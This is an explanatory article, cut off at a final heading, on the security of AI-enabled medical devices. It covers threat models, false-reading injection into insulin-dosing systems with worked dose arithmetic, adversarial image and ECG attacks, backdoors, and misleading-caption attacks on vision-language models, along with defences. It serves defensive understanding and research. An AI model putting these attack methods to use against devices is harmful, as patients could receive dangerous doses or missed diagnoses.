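# Security of AI-Enabled Medical Devices: Compromise, Privilege Escalation and Defences

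## What an AI-enabled medical device is and how an attack on one is described

An AI-enabled medical device is hardware or software with a medical purpose that uses a trained model to produce or shape its output. The model is a program that a developer fits to past patient data so that it can turn a new scan, heart trace or set of measurements into a prediction, recommendation or command. Hospitals use these devices to flag suspected tumours on scans and measure the heart on ultrasound. Patients use them at home to track a heart rhythm or work out a drug dose.

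An attacker who makes such a device give a wrong answer, or no answer, can harm a patient without meeting them. Some attacks are specific to machine learning, such as changing an image too slightly for a radiologist to notice or adding false labels to the training data. Others are ordinary computer intrusions that exploit stolen passwords or unpatched operating systems. A medical device needs protection against both kinds, but researchers have tended to study them separately. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue that work on AI security pays little attention to the device, while work on embedded security deals with firmware, cryptographic keys and communication protocols.

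### Software sold alone and software sold inside hardware

Regulators use near-identical names for the two main types of AI-enabled medical device. "Software as a medical device" runs on a general-purpose computer or phone, while "software in a medical device" comes bundled with hardware from the same company. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) gives d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses, as an example of the first, and GI Genius, an endoscopy unit that detects lesions in the gut, as an example of the second. Standalone software is more common among recently authorised devices. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 86 AI devices authorised in the US in the second quarter of 2026, of which 63 were standalone software.

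The distinction between standalone software and software built into a device matters less for security than it sounds, because standalone software still has to run on a computer. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, works with a Topcon camera that comes with a PC running Windows 7, and Mitra and colleagues point to known vulnerabilities in that operating system. GI Genius comes built into its own hardware, but they list the endoscope camera, a third-party component, as a possible way for an attacker to get in.

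### How many there are

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. The 4 September 2026 update contains 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Cardiovascular devices are second with 154. Six entries date from 2015, compared with 335 from 2025. As of September 2026, Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI or a large language model.

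These figures count authorisations, not how many hospitals or patients use each product, and Mitra and colleagues warn that the list is not comprehensive. The number of entries in a specialty is also a poor guide to its risk. Radiology supplies most of the entries, but the same researchers found relatively more reports of adverse events for devices in clinical chemistry (which includes glucose management), cardiology and neurology. Many heart and glucose monitors run on a patient's phone with no clinician continuously watching, whereas a radiologist normally signs off a scan.

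### From the patient to the treatment

Most of these devices move data through the same stages. In a simplified example, a heart-rhythm monitor's sensor is an adhesive patch on the chest that records the heart's electrical signal. A Bluetooth link carries the recording to the patient's phone, where an app (the interface) stores it, displays it and forwards it over the mobile network. The model runs on a cloud server and labels the rhythm as normal or abnormal. This label is the output, and it goes to a cardiologist, who decides whether to treat.

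In other designs the output goes to an actuator, a part that acts physically on the patient, such as a drug pump. Nobody has to approve the command first. This arrangement is rarer than discussions of medical AI might suggest. For example, Mitra and colleagues noted in 2025 that the automated insulin pumps then on the market did not use machine learning, but expected that to change.

The model can run on the device itself or in the cloud. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026) describes the trade-off for handheld scanners. Running the model on the scanner avoids the network entirely, but the model has to fit within the limits of a small processor and battery. A cloud model doesn't have those limits, but it is exposed to every connectivity and security problem on the network route to it. Some products leave the choice to whoever sets them up, so two patients with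 the same app may have systems that differ in their exposure to attack.

Very often no single company makes the whole chain. One firm makes the patch, another the phone and a third the phone's operating system, while the company that trained the model may rent its server from a fourth. The patch, the phone and anything else that sends data to the model or carries out its commands are peripherals. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with cars and industrial control, where one manufacturer typically designs and integrates both the device and its cloud software and can apply the same security assumptions throughout. With medical devices, patients or hospital staff without security expertise often do the final assembly after the sale. The software may also work with several brands of each peripheral, each with its own flaws. So a developer can secure its own code thoroughly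 and still be unable to predict how safe the assembled system will be. *SAMD* adds that the developer may be liable anyway, because its product generates the clinical decision.

The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), uses "medical device system" to mean the device plus whatever it connects to, including hospital networks, other devices and the servers that deliver software updates.

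### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or configuration that an attacker can use. A publicly reported vulnerability usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies its entry in a registry that the non-profit MITRE maintains. CVE-2017-0144, for instance, is the Windows file-sharing flaw through which the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017.

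Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The base score combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with how much damage follows. The difficulty depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network or needs physical access to the machine, whether they need an account first, and whether a user has to click something. A score of 9 or above counts as critical. The base score describes the flaw in general and does not reflect what the affected component does for a patient, so a medium-scoring flaw in a component that sets a dose may be more worrying than a critical one in a component that prints labels.

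A known vulnerability is also not yet an attack. Mitra and colleagues cite a survey that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical devices. Of these vulnerabilities, 160 had a public exploit, a working method that others can reuse. The other 833 were real flaws, but an attacker would have had to develop more of the method themselves.

Privilege is what a user or program is allowed to read, change or run on a system. For example, a nurse's account may be able to open reports, while an administrator's account can install software and switch off logging. Intruders seldom start with the privileges they want. They start with a foothold, the first machine or account they control, which might be a clerk's workstation after a successful phishing email. They may then gain higher privileges on that machine, or use what they find on it to reach other machines, which is called lateral movement.

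An FBI notification cited by Mitra and colleagues reported that about 53% of hospitals' connected medical and other smart devices had known critical vulnerabilities. An attacker may not need to reach the AI-enabled device itself. Mitra and colleagues list the hospital's image archive as a possible entry point to MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Someone who can alter images in the archive can mislead the model.

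### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists classify damage by which of three properties it harms. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered the data or software without authorisation. Availability means the system works when someone needs it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses nearly the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality.

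Where treatment depends on a device, altered data or an outage can be worse than a leak of private records, which is often the worst case in an office. A stolen heart trace is a serious wrong to the patient but does not change their current treatment. An altered trace can lead a cardiologist to withhold a drug, and a failed server can leave the cardiologist with no trace at all. Most of the real incidents in the FDA guidance are failures of availability. Cyberattacks have disabled devices and whole hospital networks, and a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital forced staff to send patients elsewhere. The harm from an outage depends on the fallback, since a radiologist whose AI tool fails can still read the scan, but a patient whose pump fails may have no substitute.

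Confidentiality still matters because secrets help an attacker prepare. Oesch and colleagues point out that someone who extracts a model's internal parameters (its weights) from one captured device can use them to design misleading inputs, which will probably work on other devices built for the same task. Protecting one property can also weaken another. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering. In an example from Oesch and colleagues, an attacker could trigger that response on purpose to shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment.

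### Three positions an attacker can hold

The most useful way to classify attacks on these devices is by what the attacker controls: the model's inputs, the model itself, or the machine it runs on. NIST's taxonomy covers part of this. It classifies attackers by capabilities such as control of the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs during use, and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. If the heart monitor reports a normal rhythm when its wearer has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the wearer faces the same danger whichever of the three the attacker controlled.

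An attacker who controls the model's input could produce that report while the software works as its developer intended. They could tamper with the recording on its way from the patch, for example by substituting an old, healthy trace or adding a small, calculated distortion that makes the model assign the wrong label.

An attacker who controls the model can leave the recording unaltered. They might have added mislabelled traces to the training data months earlier, or replaced the finished model file with an altered one. If the corruption happened before release, every patient whose device uses that version is exposed. The attacker may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model mislabel traces only when a particular pattern appears. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs during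 use, so they combine control of the model with control of the recording.

An intruder with administrator privileges on the server needs none of these techniques. They can leave the recording and the model unaltered and change "atrial fibrillation" to "normal" in the report. They could also swap the model or edit the recording, so this position usually includes the other two.

The three cases leave different evidence. If the attacker substituted a healthy recording, a cardiologist who checks the stored recording will see a normal rhythm and agree with the device. In the other two cases, the stored recording shows the irregular rhythm. Running it through a fresh installation helps to tell these two cases apart, because a model that was corrupted before release will repeat the mistake, while a sound model on a clean machine will read the rhythm correctly.

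The position an attacker gains from a break-in depends on where the model runs. Malware on the patient's phone controls only the model's input if the model runs in the cloud, but may control everything if the model runs on the phone. Similarly, a strong defence in one part of the system does not protect the others. Oesch and colleagues note that a model with perfectly protected weights can still be fooled by an altered image, and that an official release can still contain a backdoor.

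### Stating the threat

Whether a device is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model therefore states who might attack, what access they have, what they want and what the defender must protect. A good one also states how much the attacker knows about the AI model, from full knowledge of its workings ("white-box") to only what they can learn by submitting inputs and observing the results ("black-box").

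Oesch and colleagues sort access into four rough grades: choosing inputs and observing outputs, controlling software on the device, physically holding the device, and taking its chips apart in a laboratory. A higher grade does not always include the lower ones, since someone who steals a device does not automatically control the protected code inside it. They also want every security claim to state how many queries, how much time, what equipment and how many captured devices the attacker is assumed to have. This is sensible because a defence that withstands a hundred attempts may fail against a million.

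Three attackers who might all take an interest in the heart monitor would need quite different threat models.

| | Remote criminal | Insider | Someone targeting one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual aim | Ransom, or data to sell | Revenge, profit or concealment | Harm to a known person |
| Starting access | An internet-facing system or a stolen login | A valid account and a reason to be in the room | The patient's home, phone or wireless range |
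| Useful knowledge | Common software flaws | Who checks what, and when | The patient's condition and habits |
| Likeliest position | The machine | The machine or the model | What the model sees |
| Main damage | Availability | Integrity | Integrity, for one patient |

A criminal may not know or care that a server holds a medical model, since encrypting it for ransom pays just as well either way. Prompt software updates and a hospital network split into separate zones are reasonable defences against this attack. They do little to stop an employee of the model's developer who is authorised to edit the training data. Defending against that employee requires records of who changed what and a second person to approve changes. An attacker targeting one person might never touch a hospital or company system.

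The evidence for the three is uneven. The attacks that the FDA guidance names, WannaCry and the German case, both used ransomware, and neither involved misleading a model or targeting a particular patient.

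## How false readings reach the model through connected equipment

An attacker who controls only a model's input can manipulate its output by supplying fabricated or altered measurements while the model is in use. Researchers call this false data injection. Much of the research concerns diabetes, where a false reading can lead directly to a harmful dose.

### What a false reading does to an insulin dose

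People with type 1 diabetes no longer produce insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood, so they inject it or wear a pump. To calculate the dose that corrects a high reading, they subtract their target from the reading and divide the result by the amount that one unit of insulin lowers their glucose.

Suppose a patient has a target glucose of 110 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50. If their glucose is 150, they need (150 − 110) ÷ 50 = 0.8 units. If an attacker changes the reading to 200, the calculated dose rises to (200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units, which lowers the patient's glucose by 90, to about 60. Doctors typically define hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, as anything under 70, the threshold given in *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026).

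Under this rule the patient's glucose ends up below target by exactly as much as the reading was too high, however sensitive they are to insulin. With a target of 110 mg/dL, any error above 40 mg/dL is enough to cause hypoglycaemia. Real dosing also has to allow for food and for insulin still active from earlier doses. In *GlucOS*, a design for automated insulin delivery, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) point out that insulin cannot be removed from the body once delivered, and that untreated severe hypoglycaemia can kill within hours.

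False low readings are dangerous too, since they lead a patient or pump to withhold insulin. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent recall of one production line's glucose sensors, which read too low. Users had high glucose for days without realising it, and the reports included 736 severe adverse events and 7 deaths. This was a fault, not an attack, but it shows that people act on wrong readings and that the error can go unnoticed for a long time.

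### The routes in

The reading may already be wrong when it leaves the sensor. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) cites flaws in the built-in software of commercial glucose meters that let an attacker change the values a meter sends. An attacker can also interfere with the measurement physically. Oxehealth Vital Signs, for instance, measures pulse and breathing through a camera, and some cameras register infrared light that people cannot see. The infrared attack cited in the paper was on self-driving cars, so it is evidence that some cameras are vulnerable, but not that this monitor is.

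Attackers can also alter readings as they travel over a wireless link. A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the body, typically sends its readings to a phone over Bluetooth. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone intercepts a reading and passes on a different one. Bluetooth offers authentication, which checks the identity of the connecting device, and encryption, which scrambles the data, but both are optional, according to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*, a 2024 review. The attacker has to be within radio range, so the attack is easier for insiders and people who can get near the patient's home.

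An attacker who gets malicious software onto the phone does not have to be nearby. The 2024 review mentions corrupt downloads and other installed apps as ways this can happen. Besides the sensor's readings, the app may hold records of the patient's meals, finger-prick tests and recent insulin doses. The phone usually sends readings on to a cloud service, whose own interface may have flaws.

Hospital imaging has a different weak point, the image store (a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS). The scanner saves an image there and the model collects it later, so the attacker doesn't need to be present at the scan. For MammoScreen, the breast cancer detector, Mitra and colleagues list a published, remotely exploitable PACS flaw, CVE-2017-14008. An attacker might substitute another patient's scan or add a calculated distortion too faint for a radiologist to see. If the radiologist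 opens the same stored file to check the model's result, they are working from the same false data.

An attacker could also alter an image before it reaches any archive. The 2024 paper suggests that malicious software on the Windows 7 computer supplied with IDx-DR's retinal camera could change the photographs on their way to the model. IDx-DR's developers had assessed the security of their own software but not of the camera. The vendor had decided not to release a fix for one of the Windows 7 flaws because it expected most users to move to Windows 10.

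### Why read access makes write access more dangerous

Security teams often rate each flaw separately, so one that lets an attacker change glucose readings looks serious, while one that only lets them read data on the patient's phone looks like a privacy problem. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that this underestimates the second flaw when the same patient's equipment has both.

A false reading has to be believable. A sudden glucose reading of 200 mg/dL in the middle of the night, hours after the last meal, might make a patient suspicious, but the same reading an hour after a large dinner looks ordinary. An attacker who can read the meal log and the latest insulin dose can choose a plausible value and the right time to send it.

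Reading the commands sent to the insulin pump helps an attacker even more, because it shows how the system responds. The researchers expect such attacks to succeed more often with the same or smaller changes to the readings. They would therefore raise the rating of an eavesdropping flaw in the pump from low risk to high risk when the pump is part of a connected system.

### The blood glucose case study

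In the same 2024 paper, researchers tested the idea on a system modelled on DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorised app that recommends insulin doses. A continuous glucose monitor sends readings over Bluetooth to a phone app, which forwards them to a model in the cloud. The model forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the forecast determines the suggested dose. The researchers assumed that the insulin pump and the cloud server were secure.

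The assumed attacker had fairly modest powers. The attacker could change only the glucose monitor's readings, but could read the other data on the phone. The goal was to make the model forecast high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low, so that the system would recommend insulin the patient did not need.

DreaMed's algorithm is confidential, so the team attacked a public model instead. Rubin-Falcone and colleagues had built that model as a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network suited to sequences of measurements. Its root mean square error was 18.2 mg/dL for glucose predictions 30 minutes ahead and 31.7 mg/dL for predictions 60 minutes ahead. The team used data from six people with type 1 diabetes in the public OhioT1DM dataset, each with eight weeks of readings taken about every five minutes.

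The researchers then used URET, a general-purpose attack toolkit, to search for false readings that would raise the forecast. To keep the readings physiologically plausible, they restricted them to 125–499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180–499 mg/dL for a patient two hours after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose in each state, and the upper limit is the highest reading in the dataset.

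The attack worked on every patient, but its success rate varied. The percentages below are the share of readings for which the model wrongly put the patient in the high range.

| True glucose | Scenario | Least susceptible patient | Most susceptible patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

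Fasting patients were easier to attack because their readings had to be changed by less. The bottom row of the table is the most alarming because it covers patients whose glucose is already too low and who might be told to take insulin. The attack succeeded every time for one patient.

These rates count wrong forecasts as successes, whether or not the resulting dose would be dangerous. Under the simple correction rule, a fasting patient at 100 whose forecast comes out at 126 would take about 0.3 units and drop to 84, which is harmless. A patient at 65 with the same forecast would drop to 49, which is dangerously low.

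The model forecast high glucose because it received high readings, as a good model should. More accurate forecasting would not remove this vulnerability to false readings, and might even make the forecasts follow them more closely.

The plausibility test was also loose. It set a range for each value, so it would allow a jump from 90 to 300 in five minutes, even though glucose doesn't normally rise that fast. Although the paper calls the attack black-box, a real attacker would still need some way to try readings on the model or a close copy of it, because URET ranks candidate readings by their effect on the model's error.

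The researchers altered recorded data rather than intercepting a Bluetooth signal, and they relied on published Bluetooth exploits to argue that an attacker could do the same in practice. They knew of no real attack on a blood glucose management system. The study is good evidence that false readings can steer this kind of model, but weaker evidence about how easily someone could attack DreaMed's product.

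Broadly similar forecasting models have since reached consumers. *Algor-Ethics in Diabetes Care* (Bemporad, De Domenico and Pozzilli, 2026) reports that some commercially available glucose sensors now include two-hour forecasts and features for preventing hypoglycaemia.

### An attack on a real sensor

Bird and colleagues supplied some of the missing hardware evidence in September 2026. They placed a commercial glucose sensor in a small chamber and pumped glucose solution past it, with a simulated patient determining the concentration minute by minute. A phone relayed the sensor's readings to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, whose doses fed back into the simulated patient.

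The team then used a custom phone app to overwrite the sensor's readings with higher ones, and OpenAPS increased the insulin dose in response. Sensors of this kind typically shut down when they detect abnormal or rapidly changing values, but this one kept running. It transmitted the correct glucose level during brief lapses in the attack, so the sensing part still worked. The researchers reported the attack to the manufacturer.

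The sensor's average error was 3.6% over three runs without an attack and 18.8% with the attack. The higher figure is still below the 20% that the paper uses as its criterion for acceptable clinical performance, so a check on average accuracy alone could have passed a sensor that was under attack.

The 2026 experiment used real hardware but no physical insulin pump, and it simulated only one adult eating one 60-gram meal. OpenAPS also calculates doses from fixed equations, not a trained model. The 2024 study used a trained model but no hardware. Together, the two studies make the full attack look feasible, though neither demonstrates it from sensor to AI-generated dose.

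### How many devices are exposed

Mitra and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of 15 AI-enabled devices were susceptible to false data injection, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. They searched for published flaws in each device's connected equipment and published attacks on the kind of model the device used, but did not attack any of the devices themselves. Manufacturers often don't disclose the model, so the researchers had to guess it for about half the devices.

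The paper cites the 2024 study as the source of the survey, but the two lists of devices differ. The 2024 study covered 20 devices and named a flaw in a compatible peripheral for nine of them. The paper lists 15 devices, 12 of which were in the 2024 study. The other three are DreaMed Advisor Pro, MammoScreen and the Dario glucose monitor.

The 11 appear to be the devices for which the 2025 table lists a specific published flaw in something connected to them. For the other four, it lists only a general channel such as Bluetooth or the internet. The count therefore depends heavily on what the researchers include as connected equipment. In 2024 they found no flaw in the sensors that work with d-Nav, the insulin-dosing app, but in 2025 they listed d-Nav as vulnerable because of a flaw in Android, the phone's operating system. A patient with an updated phone may not have that flaw.

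The number could also be too low. One Drop, another glucose monitor, is among the four devices without a named flaw, yet it uses Bluetooth, the link that the 2024 case study assumed an attacker could break. The 15 devices are not a random sample, so their results do not imply that about three-quarters of all authorised devices are open to attack. Still, the survey shows that published flaws in connected equipment are common across very different types of device.

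### Checking readings before the model uses them

One defence is to authenticate the readings. The sensor attaches a cryptographic code to each value, and the receiving software rejects any value whose code doesn't match. A check in the cloud can catch changes made on the wireless link or the phone. It does much less against an attacker who changes a reading on the sensor before the sensor attaches the code. In the attack by Bird and colleagues, the app overwrote readings held on the sensor, so a code added afterwards could have matched the false reading. To prevent this, the sensor must authenticate whoever tries to write to it.

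Even perfect cryptography cannot detect manipulation of the thing being measured. Venugopalan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who could use a restaurant meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate to influence the readings without touching any equipment.

A cross-check tests whether a reading agrees with other evidence. A finger-prick test is a useful comparison in the 2024 scenario because the attacker could not alter it. The comparison is much less useful if both results pass through the same compromised phone. An attacker who can read several signals can also make a false reading consistent with the others, for example by choosing a heart rate that fits the patient's blood pressure.

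Software can also compare each reading with a forecast. The detector in *KnowSafe* (2023) predicts the next glucose value from earlier readings and insulin doses, then adds up the discrepancies until they cross a threshold. A sudden, large change should stand out, but small, long-lasting errors are harder to distinguish from normal variation. Those small errors also do less harm. Under the simple dosing rule, if readings were always 20 mg/dL too high, a patient with a target of 110 mg/dL would stay at about 90.

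High accuracy figures for such detectors can be misleading. *A systematic review of security and privacy issues*, from 2021, cites a neural network that distinguished fake from genuine glucose readings with 98.1% accuracy. If its errors fell evenly on genuine and fake readings, a patient whose sensor reports every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would get five or six false alarms daily and might well start ignoring them. The test data matters too. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, from 2026, criticises an earlier detector because its developers tested it only on randomly generated false data, which is probably easier to spot than data chosen to blend in.

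*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as the glucose case study, extends that study's attack to 12 patients and tests detectors against it. Nine patients were relatively easy targets. The other three tended to have more of their genuine readings in the healthy range. One type of detector caught 27.5% more of the false readings when trained on those three patients alone than when trained on all 12, with little increase in false alarms.

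People with the least stable glucose may be the hardest to protect, because a false high reading resembles the usual readings of a patient whose glucose is often high. In the group's example, a detector trained on all 12 people missed many false readings for the patient with the lowest share of normal values.

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with intensive-care data as well as glucose data. The detector checks readings before they reach the model. When it flags one, the patient can review the value or the sensor can measure again. Selective training improved detection by an average of 16.2% against attackers with limited knowledge of the model, but by only 3.93% against attackers with full knowledge of it. In both cases, the attacker did not know about the detector and did not try to evade it. *ROAST* also acknowledges that a plausible false value may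 look reasonable to the patient, especially under time pressure.

Dose limits add further protection, but they may depend on the same readings. *GlucOS* restricts its AI model's doses by comparing them with those from a simpler, more cautious calculation. Both the model and the calculation use the glucose sensor, and Venugopalan and colleagues explicitly exclude tampered sensors from their threat model.

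## How altered images and signals mislead the model

An attacker who raises a glucose reading from 150 to 200 has to use a plainly false number. But because scans and heart traces contain thousands of values, an attacker can change the model's answer by altering each value too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered, by calculation, to produce a wrong output.

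### How tiny changes add up

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss as large as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem in roughly this form:

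maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original input, such as the pixel values of a scan, and y is its correct label. L is the loss and θ stands for the model's parameters. The change to the input is δ, with one value δᵢ for each pixel, and ε (epsilon) is the most any pixel may change. This limit is a rough substitute for requiring that nobody notice the change.

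The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01. The model reports a tumour if the score is above 0. This scan scores 0.7.

The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Every change lowers the score, on average by only 0.0001, but over 10,000 pixels the total reduction is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. The score drops to −0.3 and the model reports no tumour. No pixel has changed by more than about 2.5 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image.

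Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If every weight is exactly 0.01 in size, the random changes mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attack causes. A model can therefore work well with a noisy scanner and still fail against an attacker.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear model's output. This applies directly to some medical products. Mitra and colleagues list BrainScope, a brain injury test, as using logistic regression, which calculates a linear score. How exposed such a device is depends partly on how many inputs it has, because the combined effect of the small changes grows with the number of inputs.

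Most imaging models are deep neural networks, which are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps, recalculating the directions each time and trimming any change that exceeds ε back to ε.

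The sum above shows why many small changes can matter, but this linear explanation is probably incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the attacker's direction than along a random one.

### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker who has the model's parameters (white-box access) can calculate how to change each pixel to make the output worse. An attacker who can only submit images and see the results has to try different changes and keep the ones that work. This takes many queries, which a hospital or vendor can limit or notice.

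A third option needs no queries to the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it and uses them on the real one. These examples often transfer, meaning they also fool the real model, because models that learn the same task tend to make the same mistakes, even with different designs or training data. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, pointed out that transfer may be easier in medicine because most successful published imaging models were adapted from one of a few networks already trained on everyday photographs.

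The attacker may not need to calculate a new alteration for each patient. The 2024 paper *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes "universal" perturbations, single patterns that can fool a network when added to any input.

### The early medical attacks

Finlayson and colleagues used public data to build three models, one each to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They limited the invisible changes to an ε of 0.02. They created the transferred attacks on a second model with the same design as the target, which probably made transfer easier than it would be against an unknown product. The table shows the accuracy of each model.

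| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, parameters known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible calculated patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The attack could reduce accuracy to zero, well below guessing, because it pushed every image towards the wrong one of two answers. Anyone looking at the picture would notice the calculated patch, but it works on any image without further calculation. A patch made from a real image, included for comparison, reduced accuracy far less.

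A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) brought the problem to a wider audience with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. They wrote that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care.

Standard attacks add jagged steps to an electrocardiogram (ECG) that no heart would produce. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues solved this by averaging each change with its neighbours in time (their work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020). They attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying single-lead recordings, the kind a smartwatch makes. The dataset had 8,528 recordings, and the team kept a tenth of them for testing.

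The network was 88% accurate on normal traces. Using full access to its parameters, the researchers altered the test traces and changed its diagnosis on 74% of those it had classified correctly, which implies an accuracy of about 23% under attack. Two specialists who compared altered traces with the originals almost always put both in the same class. The researchers also made 1,000 variations of one altered trace by adding more noise and smoothing it. The network still misclassified all 1,000, so a successful attack doesn't depend on one exact set of values.

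### Changing the file or changing what the sensor records

All these experiments altered digital data, which gives the attacker exact control over each value. A physical attack happens at or before the sensor, so its effect has to survive movement, electrical noise and any processing by the device.

Ono and colleagues (2021) built a signal generator that injected calculated disturbances into an ECG sensor's readings (*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*). Finlayson and colleagues (2018) suggest that someone could attach a calculated patch to a camera lens, although they only tested patches digitally. They also argue that medical images are easier to attack physically than road scenes, because staff take them from standard positions with standard exposure.

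As with authenticated glucose readings, a hash (a short digital fingerprint of the file) stored when the image is captured would reveal a later change in the image archive, but not a patch on the lens, which alters the image before the hash is made.

### Attacks on current models

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, attacked a model that outlines lumps in the thyroid. They trained it on a Stanford collection of 192 nodules and attacked one image for each of the 31 nodules in the test set. The attacker could query the model up to 500 times per image and saw only the outlines it returned. The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap.

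The first attack added noise along the edge of the nodule that imitated speckle, the natural graininess of ultrasound, and reduced the average score from 0.76 to 0.47. A second attack disturbed the texture of the image and reduced the score to 0.65. A general-purpose attack with the same number of queries reduced it only to 0.75, so knowledge of ultrasound clearly helped. An error as large as the one caused by the speckle attack could affect measurements of a nodule's size or growth, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

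The 0.47 may not reflect what a real attacker would achieve. The attack compared each attempt with a radiologist's correct outline, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. The changes were also fairly large in places, up to 0.27 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and no radiologist checked whether they were noticeable.

Much smaller changes can mislead some models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which an ε of 0.004, about one step of grey in an 8-bit image, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. Another 2026 paper, *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, cites a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, whose accuracy fell from 90.1% to 27.38% under the one-step gradient attack.

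Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, are a newer target. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on six of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The researchers built the attack on four freely available image models, then transferred it to these six, using 1,000 images that included X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and skin photographs. They could change each pixel by at most 16/255, or about 6%, of its full range.

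The attack changes only the background of the scan, leaving the suspicious area untouched. It calculates these changes to draw the model's attention away from that area. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour on the original scan described the altered one as normal.

A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The average was 0.79 for InternVL, an open model, and about 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lowering the limit to 4/255 cut the score from 0.74 to 0.43 for Qwen, another open model. The GPT-5 figures are hard to use because the text gives 0.225 as the highest score for a rival attack, but the results table lists several rival attacks with higher scores.

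These scores are not error rates. The study does not compare accuracy before and after the attack, so some of each score may reflect mistakes the models would have made anyway. A separate test on 100 chest X-rays is easier to interpret. In that test, the attack caused one specialised medical model to misclassify images more than 90% of the time.

Vision-language models can also fail without any change to the pixels. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's performance dropped significantly when researchers paired medical images with misleading captions. An attacker could do this without any calculation, by editing the text that accompanies an image. As of September 2026, the FDA's list included no device built on a vision-language model, so these results mostly concern general tools and research models.

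### Why not just swap the scan?

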